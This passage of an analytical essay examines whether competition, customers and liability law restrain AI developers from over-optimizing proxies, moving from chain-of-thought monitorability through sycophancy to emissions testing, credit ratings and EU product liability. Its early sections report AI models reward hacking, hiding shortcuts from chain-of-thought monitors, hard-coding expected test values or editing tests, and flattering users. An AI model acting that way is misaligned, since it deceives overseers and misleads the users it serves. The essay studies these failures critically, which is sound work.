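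It would be more informative to know which kinds of training a developer drops the penalty from. If the developer drops it only when training on mathematics, better proxies are enough to explain the change. If the developer also drops it when training on user approval, the kind of reward that helped make OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users in 2025, it has loosened the limit where the proxy is still poor. Competition would then be a more likely cause, although the developer might also be trying to save computing power.

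Programming falls between these two cases. A program that passes its tests may be correct, or it may just detect the tests and return the expected results. Developers call the second reward hacking, and a KL penalty is one of several ways to limit it. Better tests are another, and they don't limit real improvement in programming.

### What happened when Google penalized a model's reasoning

Developers can also try to stop reward hacking by penalizing a model whenever it writes about cheating. Google chooses not to, as Dragan and Popa (2026) explain in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. A model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, often shows when it is taking a shortcut. If training punishes the model for admitting this, it may learn to take the shortcut without mentioning it.

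In a small training run at Google, a penalty for shortcuts accidentally covered the written reasoning as well. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's safety report. During the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

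If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number of silent ones rose from about 11 to 46. A manager who tracked only the model's language would have reported a large improvement. Training against talk of cheating, which is a proxy for cheating, produced another case of Goodhart's law.

Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. However, the evidence comes from a small run that wasn't part of any production model, and Google inferred hacking partly from features of the solutions.

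Google's policy limits how it trains its models, but this run suggests that the limit may sacrifice little performance, because a penalty that hides shortcuts without reducing them does nothing for customers. The policy does make Google's models look worse, since they will keep writing about shortcuts that another company's models might have learned to conceal. Google also has to remove opportunities to cheat from its training tasks one by one, which takes more work than penalizing models for writing about shortcuts.

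### The cost of readable reasoning

Keeping a model's reasoning readable can also require more computing power. OpenAI studied this with 13 evaluations of monitorability, meaning how well an observer can predict a model's behavior, including misbehavior, from what it writes and does. In *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), OpenAI reports that reading the reasoning worked much better than watching only actions and answers, and that models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor. Guan, Wang and colleagues give the full account in *Monitoring Monitorability*.

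The researchers trained a family of models of different sizes and compared them at equal levels of capability. A company could run a smaller model that reasons for longer instead of a large one that reasons only a little. The smaller model would perform about as well and be easier to monitor, but it would need more computing power. Using that power on the large model instead would give slightly better results that were harder to monitor. OpenAI calls the difference a monitorability tax, a kind of alignment tax.

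Suppose the large model costs $5 per million words and needs 1,000 words of reasoning for a ticket, while the small one costs $1 per million and needs 8,000. Switching to the small model would raise the bill for each ticket from 0.5 to 0.8 cents. The payment company could easily afford this, but a customer would have to wait while the agent wrote eight times as much. OpenAI left waiting time out of its comparison, so the comparison may understate the tax for companies that compete on speed. OpenAI also trained each model only once, and tested capability only in mathematics, science and programming.

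In December 2025 this tax looked avoidable for the time being, because reinforcement learning had not noticeably harmed monitorability in two of OpenAI's largest training runs. Nine months later the company released GPT-6 Astra. Its documentation describes a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

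OpenAI responded by monitoring all of Astra's work with tools for outside customers, at what it called "significant compute cost". So the company was willing to spend money on safety, but it spent it on extra monitoring of a less readable model instead of holding the model back until its reasoning was as readable as before. A monitor has less reasoning to check when the model writes less of it down, so the extra monitoring may not have restored all the lost protection.

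Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has warned against a race into unmonitorability. Pachocki also helped write *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), in which researchers from several organizations urged frontier developers to consider how their decisions affect readable reasoning. His warning shows that a senior developer takes this pressure seriously, but not that a rival's progress caused Astra's decline.

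Ordinary technical progress may be enough to make models harder to monitor through their written reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied two warning signs: how well a model solves problems without writing out its reasoning, and how well it can control what it writes there. Base models that were better at predicting text and some design changes improved the first ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase the second. Both measures are imperfect, but OpenAI concludes that more intelligent models will become harder to monitor in this way.

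A developer could therefore lose readable reasoning without anyone deciding to loosen a limit. Companies already compete to build models that predict text better. A customer comparing two help-desk agents sees their prices, speed and answers, but usually not their full reasoning. To keep the reasoning readable, a developer would have to choose to give up some performance or spend more on computing.

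Cheaper methods could make that choice easier. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) proposes an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. This stage doesn't use a monitor's verdicts, so the model isn't directly rewarded for fooling one. Monitorability improved in all three test models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor. The reward is still a proxy, though, and a developer would need to check that it keeps working when training optimizes it much harder.

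### What outsiders can find out

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has more than 90 pages, but only about one covers how Google trained the model. Even openly published training recipes can be hard to learn accurately from secondary sources. For example, *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* includes a KL penalty in DAPO's formula, but the original has none.

An outsider who knew whether a developer uses a penalty would still know little about how strictly it limits training. A penalty with a tiny coefficient β has almost no effect, and a developer that uses no penalty may limit training by stopping early. To judge whether a company had loosened its limits, an outsider would need to know how three things changed during training: the model's drift from its starting point, its proxy score, and its score on a separate measure that training never rewarded. A company could publish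 those three curves without revealing its data or the design of its model.

Outsiders can test a model's behavior without knowing its training settings. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This counts against the simplest version of the race view, in which each new generation exploits its proxies more than the last. But better tests, tighter limits or a model's ability to recognize an evaluation could each produce that result, and they have different implications for how the model will behave in real use.

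Tests can also arrive too late. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro has unusually strong control over its written reasoning, but nobody knew this when it was released because the benchmark for measuring it didn't exist yet.

People with access to the training process can learn more. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with co-authors from OpenAI and Anthropic, introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more or less common. Applied to a real training run, this method could help show whether a weaker penalty or a flawed reward had increased cheating. Regulators may also see more than the public, because the EU's code of practice, according to Constantin, has developers report on monitorability to the EU's AI Office. Officials there could compare companies to see whether readability falls fastest at those trying to catch up.

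## Do customers punish products that game their metrics?

Customers can't see how a developer trained a model, but they use the model every day. People who think markets reward caution expect customers to leave when a product games its metrics, that is, raises a score without doing the work the score is meant to measure. In the earlier rule for optimization strength, v was the fraction of the shortfall from gaming that customers notice and punish. For v to be high, the gaming must be visible to customers and must hurt them.

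### Code that only passes the tests

Programmers who use AI can often see when it games a metric, and this wastes their time. In February 2025 Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model that many people used to write software. Anthropic described one kind of gaming in the model's system card, a report on its testing and risks, under the title "Excessive Focus on Passing Tests". The model sometimes wrote code that returned the exact values the tests expected, and sometimes changed the tests to match its code, typically after several attempts at a real solution had failed.

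Suppose a programmer asks for code that calculates shipping costs, and the tests cover three orders. The model could write code that just stores the three correct answers and passes every test. Anthropic called this special-casing. The code would fail on the fourth order, and the programmer would probably find out within days, so v should be close to 1.

Anthropic noticed the problem in its own evaluations. User testing missed the problem because it was rare in normal use, according to a passage quoted in *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking*. If a model cheats on one task in 500, a team that tries 300 tasks has a 55% chance of seeing no cheating. Once programmers give the model a million tasks, it will cheat on about 2,000 of them, and some people will complain.

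Programmers did complain, and later models improved. In the system card for its next generation of models (quoted in an online forum by Taucher, 2025), Anthropic acknowledged that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had tended to take such shortcuts. Anthropic released the new models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, in May 2025 and said they were 65% less likely to use shortcuts or loopholes on tasks that invite them. The report Cawley described suggests that newer models had improved further by 2026.

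We would expect this if customers punish gaming they can see. But Anthropic knew about the problem when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so it might have fixed the problem even without complaints. It also released the model with the problem only partly solved, which suggests it didn't expect to lose many customers over it.

Customers also can't easily check how much a developer has reduced cheating in its models. A programmer can tell that a program doesn't work, but not whether one company's model cheats twice as often as another's. Published figures can also be wrong. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the Claude 4 models gave wrong figures for a test of impossible coding tasks. Anthropic published the correct figures in August and fixed the card in September.

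Also, customers can only complain about gaming they notice, so a developer that trained its models on those complaints could end up with fewer crude shortcuts but just as many subtle ones.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

Users can also like a product that games its metrics. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that caused GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, to flatter users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Sycophancy is AI researchers' term for this tendency to please and agree with users.

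OpenAI had added a reward based on whether users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on an answer. These clicks are a useful proxy, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them to one that helps them. OpenAI initially assessed that the new reward and several other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

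The company's checks before release gave conflicting results:

- Its automated evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy.
- In an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product on separate groups of users, the small group that tried the new model seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers said that the model's behavior felt slightly off.

OpenAI sided with the users and released the update, which it later called "the wrong call". By Sunday, two days after completing the release, OpenAI had concluded from its monitoring and users' feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

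The fast rollback suggests that users do punish flattery, although the A/B test had seemed to show that they liked it. One likely explanation is that people enjoy the praise when they judge one answer at a time, and see the problem only after ChatGPT has praised several bad ideas or other people have posted examples. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a forum post, quotes OpenAI's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

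When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users complained that they had lost a warmer model they were attached to. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying customers. Users protested again when the company removed the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, although OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day.

These protests don't clearly show that users wanted flattery. The users were defending the version that OpenAI had restored, not the April update, and they may have valued its style or simply disliked the change. But the 0.1% figure understates demand for GPT-4o, because people with free accounts couldn't choose it. OpenAI still faced an angry reaction for withdrawing a model that critics considered too agreeable, and a company that expects such a reaction has a reason to keep its next model agreeable.

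### How much people prefer a flattering model

An experiment can separate flattery from a model's other qualities. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, Science, 2026) first measured how often 11 AI models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did. The paper also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that all of these writers were in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases.

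The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a conflict and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behavior. In the third, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model for eight rounds. Afterwards, they rated how right they had been and how willing they were to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The table shows how the ratings of people who got flattering replies differed from those of people who got critical ones:

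| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or neutral writing style | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, with the reply attributed to a person or an AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Neither a neutral style nor the knowledge that an AI had written the reply protected people from these effects.

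Participants still preferred the flattering model. They rated its answers 9–15% higher in quality and trusted it more. Their stated willingness to use it again was 13% higher in the live chat and in the one imagined-conflict experiment for which Cheng and colleagues report the figure. Many described it as objective or fair, so they liked the gaming partly because they didn't recognize it.

The 13% probably overstates what a company would lose by making its model less flattering. The experiments compared only a model that endorsed people's behavior and one that disapproved of it, and a less flattering model wouldn't have to criticize everyone. Participants also rated the model after a single session, and someone who loses a friend by following the endorsing model's advice might think less of it later.

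Some evidence does come from real use. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study of conversations with Claude in which users' beliefs, values or actions became less aligned with reality. Users tended to rate these conversations favorably.

In the rule for optimization strength, revenue was 10x − vx², where x is how hard the company optimizes. If customers like part of the shortfall, v is negative. With v = −0.1, revenue at x = 5 is 52.5 and the product's true value is 25. At x = 10, revenue rises to 110 while the true value falls to zero. Revenue keeps rising as the company optimizes harder, so only training costs or pressure from outside the market, such as lawsuits over engaging designs, give the company a reason to stop.

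Some of the harm also falls on the other person in the conflict, who isn't a customer and never gets an apology. Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem. The GPT-4o rollback suggests that markets can limit flattery when it becomes embarrassing, but milder flattery may be profitable.

### When customers want a lenient test

Competition can encourage businesses to game a metric when their customers benefit and other people are harmed. For example, New York State requires vehicle emissions tests to limit air pollution, and licensed private garages carry them out. Drivers want to pass whether or not their cars are clean. The state fixes the price of a test, so garages can't compete by charging less, but they can compete by being lenient.

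*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 facilities from 2007 to 2010. It compared facilities with different numbers of rivals within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks, and adjusted for each car's model, age, mileage and neighborhood. Each additional rival led a facility to pass about one more car per 100 that should have failed. The first rival had about three times as much effect.

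Facilities lose business when they fail cars. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same facility the next year, and most facilities also sell repairs. In the paper's example, a car needs about $2,200 of service and repairs a year, at a typical gross margin of 50%. Losing all of that work would reduce a facility's gross profit by $1,100 a year, as much as it collects for 100 tests at the $11 fee outside the New York City area.

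The researchers couldn't observe fraud directly, and cars near busy clusters of garages might simply be cleaner. But three further results point to leniency:

- Nearby rivals had no such effect on facilities that test only their own organization's vehicles, such as police cars, and so have no customers to lose.
- New facilities responded about four times as strongly to rivals as established ones. About 40% of new facilities closed within a year, so they had a strong need for customers.
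- Rivals raised pass rates for cars built from 1996 to 2000, but had almost no effect on newer ones, which are harder to pass dishonestly.

The difference between older and newer cars comes from the test rules. A mechanic can erase the fault codes in a car's computer just before a test, but the computer then needs time on the road to repeat its self-checks. The state let older cars pass with two of these checks unfinished and newer cars with only one. The stricter limit made much of the cheating impractical, and competition between garages then did little harm. An industry that tests AI products could also make its tests harder to game instead of relying on customers to object.

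Competition also explains only part of the leniency, because even a garage with no close rivals wants its customers to come back for repairs. Bennett and colleagues cite estimates from California, Mexico and New York that garages fraudulently passed 20–50% of the cars that should have failed an older kind of test. Each nearby rival adds only about 1% to this fraud. *Discretion and manipulation by experts* (2012) finds that when a state tightened its emissions limits, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately, too soon for repairs to explain it.

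In 2010 New York carried out nearly 7,000 audits of vehicle inspection facilities, revoked 66 inspection licenses and suspended 109. These penalties affected roughly 2% of facilities, so a garage that passed a few cars that should have failed had a good chance of keeping its license.

### Credit ratings after a third agency grew

A company that wants to borrow money usually pays an agency to rate how likely it is to repay. The company wants a high rating, while the investors who rely on the rating, and get it for free, want an accurate one. Moody's and Standard & Poor's long dominated this business, but then a third agency, Fitch, expanded. Its share of ratings in the median industry rose from under 10% in 1997 to about a third in 2007.

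Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, compared these industries and found that the two older agencies gave higher ratings where Fitch had gained more market share. When Fitch's share was 14 percentage points higher, about one company in five had a rating one step higher, such as A instead of A−. When they compared each company with itself over time, the effect fell to about one company in nine.

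The ratings also became less useful. Companies with risky ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with safe ones where Fitch had a small share, but only 2.2 times as likely where it had a large share. Ratings there also explained less of the difference in the interest rates investors demanded.

Becker and Milbourn think competition reduced the value of a good reputation. Suppose a rating agency can earn an extra $6 million by giving generous ratings, with a 10% chance of being found out and losing $100 million in future profits. The expected loss is $10 million, so honest ratings are more profitable. If a new rival halves those future profits, the expected loss falls to $5 million, which is less than the agency gains from generous ratings. Competition can therefore weaken the fear of losing customers, because each company has less future business to protect.

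This result is disputed. Fitch might have grown fastest in industries where ratings were about to rise anyway. Becker and Milbourn found no link between its growth and an industry's profits or borrowing, and they got similar results when they predicted its growth from its 1995 market share. But when Bae, Kang and Wang controlled for unobserved differences between industries in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015), they found no relation between Fitch's market share and ratings.

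*Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* finds that the two older agencies gave governments higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ratings after DBRS, a smaller agency, gained share. Pressure from regulators weakened any tendency to inflate ratings to win business.

Competition can also improve accuracy. Becker and Milbourn cite research that found it had good effects among stock analysts. Investors who use analysts' forecasts pay for them indirectly and can soon see whether they were right. By contrast, many corporate bonds get their first rating ten or twenty years before they mature, so it can take much longer to judge whether the rating was accurate. An AI developer that pays an outside firm to test its model is in a similar position to a bond issuer that pays for a credit rating, particularly if the test concerns rare failures that may not appear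 for years.

### Why Google showed fewer ads

Gaming a metric can also hurt the company that does it, though the harm can take time to appear. Google earns money when people click on the ads in its search results. If it shows more ads, people click more at first. Over time they learn that many of the ads aren't useful and stop looking at them, which Google's researchers call ads blindness. An ordinary two-week A/B test records the extra clicks but largely misses the change in habits.

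Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, describe Google's work on measuring this change. One method has three steps:

1. Divide users at random into two groups and check that they click on ads equally often.
2. Show one group more ads than the other for several months.
3. Show both groups the same number of ads again, and compare how often they click.

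In the third step, both groups see the same pages, so any remaining difference must come from what users learned during the second step. Google can also measure learning without ending the experiment. Each day, it shows the extra ads to a fresh sample of users and compares them with people who have seen the extra ads all along. Both groups see the same pages that day, but only the long-exposed group has had time to form a habit.

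An invented example shows why this changes the best number of ads. Suppose a page with a ads earns a(10 − a) cents if users pay full attention, because each extra ad is less relevant than the last. Users gradually lose a tenth of their attention for every ad they are used to seeing. If they are now used to three ads, a short test and a long one give different answers:

| Ads per page | Revenue in a short test (cents) | Revenue after users adjust (cents) |
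|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.2 | 12.8 |
| 3 | 14.7 | 14.7 |
| 4 | 16.8 | 14.4 |
| 5 | 17.5 | 12.5 |
| 6 | 16.8 | 9.6 |

A manager who trusted the short test would move from three ads to five and expect 19% more revenue. Once users adjusted, revenue would be 15% lower than at the start. Going back to three ads would at first reduce revenue further, from 12.5 to 10.5 cents, because users would still be ignoring ads. If users took three months to recover, a manager judged on quarterly results would leave the five ads in place.

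Google cut advertising on mobile devices by 50% because of this work, according to *Focus on the Long-term* (2022), a blog post about the research. The company had found that showing fewer ads earned less in the short term but more in the long term. This is strong evidence that a company can limit its own optimization without pressure from a court or regulator. In the earlier rule, the long experiment raised v because it let managers see a loss that users had been causing all along.

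But Google was unusually well placed to benefit from waiting. It handled most American searches, so a person who learned to ignore its ads one year would probably still be using it the next. A start-up that might run out of money in six months can't wait for customers' habits to recover. The change was also less risky for Google because mobile searches were a small part of its business at the time.

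The same market power can protect a company that lets quality decline. According to Jenner & Block's *Key Takeaways from United States v. Google*, a US federal court that ruled against Google in an antitrust case noted an internal study which found that Google could make its search results worse without losing revenue. Users punished excessive ads by not clicking on them, which directly reduced Google's income. They had no way to punish worse search results that would cost Google as much, because few were likely to switch to another search engine.

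Competition therefore raises v by giving dissatisfied customers somewhere else to go, but it can also lower v by making managers too impatient to measure slow losses. Which effect is larger probably depends on how quickly customers recognize a bad product.

### Charging for each resolved ticket

When a vendor charges for each ticket its agent resolves, the business pays the bill, but its customers are the ones who need help. Suppose the payment company pays $0.99 per resolution for its help-desk agent, and 1,000 frustrated customers leave the chat in a month. If the vendor counts all their tickets as resolved, it bills $990. If 400 of those customers then send an email, and each email costs $5 to answer, the payment company spends another $2,000 on problems it has already paid the vendor to solve.

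The payment company is harmed and has a good reason to object, but it will notice only if it links its chat records to its email records. The other 600 customers may have solved their problems or given up, and the records look the same in both cases.

This form of pricing could still be better than a fixed fee, which a vendor collects even if its agent solves nothing. To find out, someone would need to compare similar businesses that pay in different ways, using a measure of solved problems that the vendor doesn't control.

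The payment company could adapt Google's method to find out what its customers have learned. It could randomly assign half of them to an agent trained hard on resolved tickets and the rest to a more cautious one. After three months, it would give everyone the cautious agent. If customers who had used the first agent then avoided the chat or asked for a person straight away more often than the others, they would have learned to distrust it. The company would also have to count the customers who had closed their accounts, since the least satisfied might be among them.

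## Do lawsuits, insurance and lost reputation make firms careful?

Customers rarely see whether the payment company checks account changes. But a court could make the company pay for hijacked accounts, an insurer could charge it more for running an unsupervised agent, and bad publicity could drive customers away. Each of these would raise φ, the share of the harm that the company bears. That share had to exceed 80% for the company to keep its $4 check.

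For lawsuits, φ is roughly three fractions multiplied together: the share of victims who make a claim, the share of claims that succeed, and the share of their losses that successful claimants recover. If half of the victims claim, 40% of those win, and the winners recover everything, φ is 0.5 × 0.4 × 1 = 20%. Even if 90% of victims claimed, 90% of those won, and the winners recovered everything, φ would only just exceed 80%. Punitive damages and legal fees can raise φ, but delay lowers it, because a company that discounts future costs at 10% a year treats a $100 payment due in six years like $56 today.

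### What Europe's new liability law covers

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 law. It applies to products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. A manufacturer must pay for the damage a defective product causes, even if the manufacturer was careful. Software counts as a product whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, and the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer.

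A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. Courts must consider whether the product can keep learning after its release. If its purpose is to prevent damage, they must also consider any failure to prevent it. When a company sells a classifier as a safeguard for agents, a victim's lawyers could cite the dangerous actions the classifier missed as evidence of a defect.

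Several of the rules suit AI agents well. A manufacturer stays liable for defects that its updates introduce, and for failing to supply security updates that the product needs. It owes the victim just as much if a hacker exploited the flaw, and neither a contract nor a national law may cap or exclude that liability. The new law also drops the €500 that victims of property damage used to bear themselves (digitalhandwerk.rocks, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026), which matters because software can repeat a €300 error 10,000 times.

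Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property they don't use only for work, and loss of data they don't use for work. If an agent wiped a customer's family photos, the customer could claim the cost of recovering them, but a company couldn't claim under the directive if an agent wiped its live database.

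The directive also doesn't cover purely financial losses, so it doesn't help the payment company's customer who loses $10,000 to a fraudster. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts the directive with JPMorgan's approach to its own AI agent, under which the client bears the agent's losses. Other laws can fill the gap. EU payment rules, for example, generally require the provider to refund payments that the customer didn't authorize. A company's φ can therefore be high for one kind of mistake its agent makes and close to zero for another.

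### Proving that the software caused the harm

Victims still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Someone with a plausible claim can ask the court to order the company to hand over relevant evidence. The court presumes that the product was defective if the company refuses, if the product violated a safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage (including a rule that requires it to keep logs), or if it obviously malfunctioned.

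If the case is still too hard to prove because the technology is complex, the victim needs to show only that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused the damage. The European Parliament and Council list machine learning as one source of this difficulty, and the victim doesn't have to explain how the AI system works. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

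Suppose a faulty AI health app injures 100 people, and 50 of them sue. If the new rules raised the number who win from 15 to 35, φ would rise from 15% to 35%. The company would have more reason to test the app, but it would still pay nothing to the 50 people who didn't sue.

A company can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, even with the most advanced knowledge available at the time. The company's own ignorance is not a defense, which removes one reason not to test. But with a new frontier model, the developer may be the only one able to run the tests that would reveal a defect.

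When an agent vendor builds its product on another company's model, both can be liable for the whole loss if the model was defective. If the vendor is too poor to pay the damages, the victim can collect from the richer developer. The developer can defend itself by showing that the vendor's design was at fault. The two companies will often disagree about this, since the same model can be safe in one product and dangerous in another.

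### Which countries are ready

A directive binds governments, so a victim generally can't sue a private company under it until a national law puts it into effect. By late summer, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished putting the directive into national law, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's review of all 27 member states. Twelve others had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress.

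Germany has since joined the countries that are ready, as its parliament passed the law on 8 October. Austria had only a ministry's draft on 4 December, five days before the deadline.

The national laws will also differ. Finland won't let companies argue that a defect was undiscoverable, while Germany will in most cases. The wording of the Finnish and Swedish proposals may make it easier for victims to benefit from the presumptions, and Reed Smith thinks courts may have to decide whether the directive allows that. No court has applied the new rules yet, so any estimate of how much the directive will change φ is a guess. Nicolas (2026) points out in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that the first rulings will have to settle when a software error entitles someone to compensation.

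### The law Europe dropped and the bills in America

The European Commission had also proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022, for claims that require proof of fault. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, it would have let courts order AI providers to hand over evidence and, under certain conditions, presume that the fault caused the harm. This could have helped people with losses outside the Product Liability Directive, such as those from discrimination by a hiring system. The Commission withdrew the proposal in October 2025 because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" among those who had to approve it, according to IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*.

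A year later the European Parliament was divided over whether to revive it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialists and Greens wanted AI companies to be liable for harm like any other manufacturer. The center-right lawmaker Arba Kokalari replied that the EU's AI Act already provides a full set of rules. But the Act mainly requires companies to take precautions, and it doesn't compensate people who are harmed anyway.

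One Green lawmaker wanted liability to cover the testing and development of AI as well as its sale. The Product Liability Directive leaves a gap there, because a company can avoid liability by proving that it hadn't put the product on the market or into service. If a model escapes from a test and damages another company's systems, the directive probably doesn't apply, and even if it did, it wouldn't compensate that company for its business losses.

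In the United States, the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, has written a model bill for states that goes further for catastrophes, because victims would not have to prove negligence, a defect or the absence of human control. A companion bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), would treat frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers.

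As introduced in February, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) would protect a frontier developer from liability for "critical harms" that it didn't cause intentionally or recklessly, if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Critical harms include the death or serious injury of at least 100 people and property damage of at least $1 billion, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026).

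Under the bill, a developer that was careless but not reckless could owe $900 million for a $900 million accident and nothing for a $1 billion one. Publishing a safety protocol gives outsiders something to check, but a developer that had published one would have less financial reason to go beyond it. OpenAI supported the bill in April. In the autumn its chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, so the company doesn't oppose all liability.

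### What courts have made companies pay

Decided cases are a better guide to φ than proposals, though there are still few of them:

| Case | Who has to pay | Amount | What happened to the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 | Air Canada | C$812 with interest and fees | Within days, reporters could no longer find the chatbot on the airline's website |
| Garcia v. Character Technologies and related suits, settled in 2026 | Character.AI and Google | Undisclosed | Character.AI had already ended open-ended chats for under-18s |
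| K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube, 2026 | Meta (70%) and YouTube (30%) | $6 million | The verdict required no change |
| New Mexico v. Meta, 2026 | Meta | $375 million | The verdict required no change |
| Benavides v. Tesla, 2025 | Tesla | About $243 million | Tesla dropped the Autopilot name in the US after a California regulator challenged it |

Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip, but the airline's policy didn't allow this. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but a tribunal in British Columbia disagreed and awarded him the difference in fare. He recovered nearly his whole loss, but most people wouldn't go to a tribunal over C$650. If the chatbot had misled 100 passengers and only he had claimed, the airline would have borne about 1% of the harm. The publicity was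 probably a stronger reason to act than the award.

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed her to pursue claims that the app was a defective product. Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for minors that November, and in January 2026 it and Google agreed to settle with her and several other families. Regulators and lawmakers were also pressing the company, so the lawsuits may not be the only reason it stopped those chats.

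The case against Meta and YouTube was about optimizing for engagement. American law generally protects platforms from lawsuits over what their users post, so the plaintiff, a young woman who had become hooked as a child, sued over features designed to keep people watching. The award is trivial for companies of that size. Even the $375 million that a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay the same week, in a case about the safety of young users, is less than Meta's revenue for a single day. But the young woman was one of many plaintiffs, and a thousand awards like hers would cost $6 billion. Customers don't give companies a reason to limit engagement, but these verdicts would if they survive appeal.

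The Tesla case concerned a 2019 crash in Florida. A driver using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, reached for a dropped phone, and the car hit and killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured her boyfriend. More than six years later, the jury put the victims' losses at $129 million. It blamed the driver for two thirds of the harm and Tesla for one third, or about $43 million, and ordered Tesla to pay another $200 million as punishment. Tesla had won two earlier trials in California over other crashes, so a large award in such cases is far from certain.

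The jury's split of the blame gives companies a reason to keep a human supervisor, who absorbs part of the liability. Without a driver, Tesla could have owed the full $129 million, plus any punitive damages. A company may therefore keep a human checkpoint that catches almost nothing, so that it can blame the person who approved the action. Removing that person would raise the company's φ and might lead it to install a better safeguard. The Future of Life Institute's bill would stop developers from using human control as a defense in the worst cases.

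### How insurance can price autonomy

An insurer can turn an uncertain lawsuit years away into a bill that arrives every year. Suppose the payment company insures its agent against claims over hijacked accounts, and the insurer charges the expected claims plus 20%. Assume that a classifier costs 10 cents per change:

| Safeguard | Cost of safeguard per change | Premium if the company is liable for all the harm | Premium if it is liable for 30% |
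|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $12.00 | $3.60 |
| Employee who catches half of harmful changes | $4.00 | $6.00 | $1.80 |
| Classifier that catches 89% | $0.10 | $1.32 | $0.40 |

If the company is liable for everything, removing the employee without a replacement saves $4 in wages and adds $6 to the premium, so the company keeps the employee or buys the classifier. If it is liable for only 30%, the premium rises by $1.80 and the company removes the employee. Insurance can pass on only the incentives that the law creates, and only if the insurer knows which safeguard the company uses.

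Some insurers assess the AI systems they cover. Armilla, which sells cover backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, assesses a client's model first and can pay out if the model later performs worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that insures agents, ties its cover to repeated testing and an audit against its own safety standard. The German reinsurer Munich Re has covered failures of AI models since 2018. These companies profit from convincing clients that AI is risky but insurable, and there is little public evidence on whether their clients have fewer accidents.

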